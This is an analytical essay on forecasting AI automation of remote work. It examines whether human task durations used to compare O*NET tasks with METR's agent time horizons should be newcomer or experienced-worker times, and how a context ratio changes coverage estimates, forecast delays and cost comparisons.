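In 2025, a team at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to estimate when AI agents could take over most remote work. They estimated how long each of O*NET's remote tasks takes a person and compared the durations with METR's trend in the length of tasks AI agents can complete. About 80% of the tasks took eight hours or less, so task length seemed unlikely to hold back automation for long. But the team didn't specify whether the estimates were for newcomers or experienced workers. If they were for experienced workers, an eight-hour horizon might cover only a quarter of the tasks, because newcomers take longer. It might still cover almost the full 80% if the gap between the two groups closes on long tasks.

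### From task descriptions to a forecast

The team reasoned that an agent can fail at any step of a task and that tasks which take people longer have more steps, so they used human time as a stand-in for the number of steps. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how long each task takes, excluding waiting time, from its description and details of the occupation. They also estimated 100 tasks by hand, and changed the model and the prompt until the two sets of estimates agreed well enough. They then calculated that if METR's horizon doubled every seven months, over 80% of the tasks would be shorter than the horizon by 2028 and nearly all by 2030.

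The team writes that Gemini estimated how long a task would take "a human", but does not say how well that person knows the work. The details of the occupation probably led Gemini to estimate times for someone who does the job, but that could be a bookkeeper in their first week or one with ten years at the firm. The hand-made estimates don't clarify which, since the team presumably had the same unspecified human in mind.

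Their own reasoning supports using newcomer time. If duration matters because it reflects the number of steps, the relevant steps are those the agent has to take. An experienced worker who remembers where last year's figures are can skip a search that an agent without that knowledge has to do.

It is also unclear how much work each duration covers. One of the team's examples is teaching economic theories, which includes planning a syllabus, giving lectures and marking. METR counts work as one long task only if it doesn't split easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. By that rule, marking 60 essays at 15 minutes each is 60 short tasks. Estimating 15 hours for the whole pile would make the work look much harder for AI than it is.

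### Coverage at different context ratios

Gemini gave a lower and an upper estimate for each task. The median task apparently had a lower estimate of two hours and an upper estimate of 20 hours. For three quarters of tasks, the lower estimate was at most a day and the upper estimate at most six days. The figure of 80% of tasks within eight hours therefore fits only the lower estimates. This may also explain why the team puts the share of tasks within AI's reach in 2026 at more than 60% in one place and nearly 20% in another.

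The lower estimates may be more realistic. Their median is close to the 2.75 hours reported by workers in Mertens and colleagues' survey, although that survey used a different selection of tasks. The longest durations also have a conversion problem. The team gives a range of 40 hours to one year for conducting and publishing research and calls this a 216-fold difference, which is correct only if a year has 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours. A working year has about 2,000 hours, which would make the difference 50-fold. METR's horizons are in working hours, so any durations the team converted this way are too long for the comparison.

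These few published figures are enough for a rough recalculation. Suppose the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. If H is the horizon in newcomer hours, k the context ratio and m the median incumbent time, then

share of tasks covered = Φ(log₂(H / (k·m)) / d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and d is the spread of the durations, measured in doublings. The lower estimates imply an m of 2 hours and a d of about 2.4. The upper ones imply 20 hours and about 1.9, counting six days as 48 working hours. The table treats all the durations as incumbent times. It includes an eight-hour horizon, as in the original comparison, and the 40-hour one in Faisal's report on GPT-6 Astra. The ratio of 12.4 is the average from METR's own code.

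| Context ratio | 8-hour horizon in incumbent time | Tasks covered, lower estimates | Tasks covered, upper estimates | 40-hour horizon in incumbent time | Tasks covered, lower estimates | Tasks covered, upper estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 80% | 24% | 40 hours | 97% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 5.3 hours | 72% | 15% | 27 hours | 94% | 59% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 50% | 4% | 10 hours | 84% | 30% |
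| 12.4 | 39 minutes | 25% | under 1% | 3.2 hours | 61% | 8% |

Applying a context ratio of 12.4 to the lower duration estimates cuts the coverage of an eight-hour horizon from 80% to 25%. Switching to the upper estimates without applying the ratio has about the same effect. The two estimates for a single task can differ by a factor of ten, so better duration estimates would improve the mapping at least as much as a better context ratio.

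A constant ratio of 12.4 is also close to the worst case. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between contractors and familiar engineers nearly disappeared on two-hour tasks, which fits a fixed delay of about 20 minutes. With that delay, an eight-hour newcomer horizon covers tasks that take incumbents up to 7 hours 40 minutes, and coverage falls only from 80% to 79%. Even if newcomers needed four extra hours on every task, coverage would still be 66%.

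"Covered" means only that the AI system should succeed at least half the time. Since 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, requiring 80% reliability reduces coverage about as much as a context ratio of 5 does. With both corrections, a 50% horizon of eight hours of newcomer work becomes about 8 minutes of incumbent work if k is 12.4, and coverage falls to about 5% even with the lower estimates.

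The mapping also applies a horizon measured on software tasks to every remote occupation. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, far more than any measured context ratio. Real work is also often messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a situation that changes during the work. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Their tasks averaged 3.2 points, but they would score writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. Correcting the hours for context doesn't account for these differences.

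### The delay in the forecast

A constant context ratio k delays the trend by log₂ k doublings, so the delay in months depends on how fast horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019–2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 131 days since 2023. The latest figure, from Faisal's report, is a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Context ratio | Doublings | Delay at 207 days | Delay at 131 days | Delay at 3.6 months |
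|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 4 months | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 2 | 14 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 12.4 | 3.6 | 25 months | 16 months | 13 months |

The ratio of 12.4 comes from only four pairs of times. Its confidence interval of 5 to 29 corresponds to a delay of 16 to 33 months at the slowest growth rate and 8 to 17 months at the fastest.

A fixed delay on each task has a smaller effect, which shrinks as horizons grow. If a newcomer always needs four extra hours, an agent needs a 12-hour newcomer horizon to match work that takes an incumbent eight hours. Going from eight hours to 12 is 0.6 of a doubling, which takes about two months at the latest rate. For work that takes an incumbent 40 hours, the agent needs a 44-hour horizon, and going from 40 to 44 takes only two weeks.

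METR's general reply to worries about constant factors is that the growth rate matters more. According to Kwa and colleagues, even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. But a ratio of 12.4 is large enough to matter. At the 218-day doubling time they used for their extrapolation, it would delay the projected date by 2.2 years, nearly half of the 4.8-year delay that would result if horizons grew half as fast.

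Faster growth has since made the reply more convincing. At a context ratio of 12.4, eight hours of an experienced worker's time correspond to 99 newcomer hours. A horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in about five months. So someone who only wants to know when AI will handle a day of an experienced employee's software work could be wrong about the ratio by a large factor and still get the year roughly right. For other occupations, uncertainty about the horizon is probably a bigger obstacle than the context ratio.

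### Whose time other measures assume

The best-known measure of which jobs AI could affect comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which counts an O*NET task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. The instructions to raters specify a worker with average expertise in the role. That is closer to an incumbent than to a newcomer, but the instructions do not specify how well the worker knows the employer.

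The choice of worker matters less for exposure than for a time horizon. Exposure compares the same worker's time with and without AI, so k cancels out if AI saves everyone the same proportion of time. But AI often helps newcomers more, as it did with the customer support agents, so raters who imagined a new employee would probably label more tasks as exposed.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is more explicit about the worker's context. Claude estimated how long the work in real conversations would take a competent professional who had no AI but already had all the relevant context. These estimates are close to incumbent times, so comparing them directly with METR's horizons would overstate AI's capability by the context ratio for that kind of work.

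Language models supply the durations for both Anthropic's estimates and the hackathon mapping, so the description of the worker could affect both. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested several wordings in 4,100 separate sessions with two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing "a skilled human professional" to "a human expert" raised Fable's estimates by 3% and lowered Sol's by 3%. Switching between the verbs "complete" and "finish" changed the estimates more, by about 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol.

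The experiment didn't test whether the choice of worker matters much to a model. "Professional" and "expert" both describe skill, and neither indicates whether the person has done the task before or knows the employer. But when the question was about a skilled human instead of the model itself, Fable's estimates were about four times as long and Sol's about three times. A prompt about someone who has done the task every week for five years might also change the estimates a great deal.

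The models' estimates were sometimes based on an unusual worker, too. Fable estimated that a person would need 240,000 minutes, or about two working years, to rebuild LuaJIT, a well-known piece of programming software. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that the models' answers to questions about humans occasionally named the person who first did the work. That person had to invent the design as well as write the code, so their time can be much longer than a newcomer's or an incumbent's.

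The missing test would take little work to run. A researcher could ask a model for a newcomer's time and an incumbent's time in separate prompts, then compare the ratio between them with measured ones. The ratio should be about 1.7 for Safelite's installers and about 12 for METR's internal issues. A model that gave a ratio of 3 for both would be applying a rule of thumb. But METR's results have been public since 2025, so a fair test would need pairs of times that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

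Existing accuracy checks can't replace this test. *BRIDGE* (2026) presents a method for predicting human task times from AI performance and compares it with language models' direct estimates of those times. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the direct estimates were consistently longer than the human times. But those human times are first-solve times, and whoever solves a challenge first is probably much faster than a typical professional. The models may have overestimated, or their estimates may be reasonable for a slower person.

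### The case for newcomer time

Newcomer time predicted AI success better than incumbent time in METR's experiment on its own code, the only one to compare the two directly. A researcher who chose newcomer time could keep METR's horizons and change only the durations assigned to O*NET tasks. For each task, the researcher would estimate how long a capable freelancer would need, given written instructions and the necessary files.

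Newcomer times are also easier to define and collect. Any qualified outsider can provide one, whereas an experienced worker's time depends on how long they have held the job.

Some evidence supports using experienced workers' times, since maintainers' times predicted an agent's success fairly well on clearly specified open-source issues. A more basic difficulty is that some tasks have no sensible newcomer time. A freelancer could spend a week on a manager's annual staff appraisals and still not know how the staff had worked during the year. The long newcomer time would wrongly suggest that a sufficiently capable agent could do the appraisals from the same instructions, when the agent would lack that information however long its time horizon.

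### The case for incumbent time

Employers pay for incumbents' hours, so those are the hours that AI has to save. Kwa and colleagues point out that AI can compete on real work only if its total cost is lower than what the maintainer's own work would cost, plus extras such as a colleague's review. Let s be the maintainer's time for a fix and r the review time, both in minutes. The maintainer's pay per minute is w, the cost of an AI attempt is c, and the chance that it succeeds is p. If the maintainer takes over whenever the AI fails, using AI pays off when

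p · (s + r) > r + c/w

The left side is the work that AI saves on average. The right side is the time spent reviewing the AI's attempt, plus the cost of running the AI, converted into minutes at the maintainer's pay rate.

If review takes 3.5 minutes, METR's average, and the AI system is free, a 5-minute fix is worth handing over when the success rate is above 41%. The earlier threshold of 70% was calculated without the time needed to review the maintainer's own fix. If an attempt costs $5, that equals about two minutes of an engineer's time at the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assume. Including it raises the threshold to 66% for a 5-minute fix and 24% for a 20-minute one.

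Using newcomers' times can make AI look much cheaper relative to human labor than it is. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would cost, but they based the human cost on the baseliners' times. At the same pay, the contractor's 81 minutes on issue 1 would cost $194, a tenth of which is $19. The maintainer fixed the issue in 5 minutes, which costs $12. An AI run could cost a tenth as much as a newcomer and still cost more than the employee whose work it replaces, even before anyone reviews the result. This doesn't show that AI was uneconomic, since many runs cost far less than a tenth of the human cost, but the comparison should have used the employee's time instead of the newcomer's.

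Incumbents' times are also the only ones that add up to the hours people actually work. The hackathon team counted every task equally, and valued the automation of 80% of tasks in five groups of remote occupations at $3.72 trillion. But a task that takes up half the week is worth more than one that comes up twice a year. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates how often workers do each of 12,495 O*NET tasks, but has to assume that all tasks in an occupation take equally long to turn these frequencies into shares of working time. That assumption doesn't work for a time-horizon mapping, because a horizon would then cover either all of an occupation's tasks or none. The mapping needs an incumbent's time for each task.

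### The case for both, with a measured ratio

In the cost formula, the chance of success p may depend on newcomer time, while s is an incumbent time. These times measure different things, so a mapping could use both and convert between them with k.

Suppose an employee spends 15 hours a week tracing errors in accounts and 25 hours drafting reports. Each error takes the employee 3 hours, and each report takes 5. A newcomer would need 12 hours for an error and 6 for a report. Errors take the newcomer so much longer because most of the work is finding where to look. The AI system has a time horizon of 8 hours, measured in newcomers' times.

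| Comparison | Tasks covered | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon against incumbent times, no conversion | Both | 100% |
| Horizon divided by the average ratio of 2.2 | Tracing errors | 38% |
| Horizon against each task's newcomer time | Drafting reports | 63% |

Only the last row fits the assumption that newcomer time predicts AI success. If we convert times with the average ratio, we get a more cautious total than if we don't convert them, but we select the wrong task.

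Treating coverage as all or nothing also hides time savings. Suppose a job takes an incumbent an hour and needs ten minutes of review, and keep the eight-hour horizon and slope of 0.6 used earlier. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, handing the job over saves about 50 minutes on average if k is 1, 35 minutes if k is 4, and 18 minutes if k is 12.4. When k is 12.4, the job falls outside the horizon because the success rate is only 41%, but handing it over would still save time on average.

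Nobody has measured k for most occupations, and multiplying a doubtful duration by a doubtful ratio can make the estimate worse. But k could be measured. If ratios within an occupation vary as much as they did on METR's four issues, timing newcomers and experienced workers on 30 tasks would give the average ratio to within about 20%. Individual tasks could still differ from that average by a factor of almost three, enough to misclassify many of them as shorter or longer than the time horizon. The study would therefore be more useful if it also recorded what makes the ratio high or low, such as a task's length and how much of the work is finding things an experienced worker already knows.
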